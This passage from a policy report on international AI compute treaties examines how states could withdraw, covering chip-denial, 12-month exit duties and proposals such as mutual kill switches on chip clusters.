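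American withdrawal also faces few domestic obstacles. Joining a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but presidents have long claimed the power to withdraw from one without the Senate's consent, and the courts have not stopped them. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

Under the certification proposal, a country that withdrew would lose access to certified markets, and the harm to it would depend on how many large economies remained. Under the chip-denial proposal, it could no longer buy chips but would keep those it had already bought. That could tempt a government to join, build up a large stock under supervision and then leave. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the council limit the number of chips produced each year, and apply stricter rules to chip-making machines than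 to chips.

Scher and colleagues also require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions afterward. They say these duties go further than any they readily found in earlier treaties. A small country might comply under pressure, but the United States would have to dismantle an industry worth trillions of dollars to leave an agreement it no longer believed in, and no other country could force it to.

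Some proposals aim to make withdrawal harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party left. Such measures would work even against a great power, because they would not depend on anyone's willingness to impose sanctions later. But by the time anyone used them, hospitals, banks and armies may run on the same chips. Each government would be giving its main rival the means to shut these services down, and a hacker who stole the codes could do the same.
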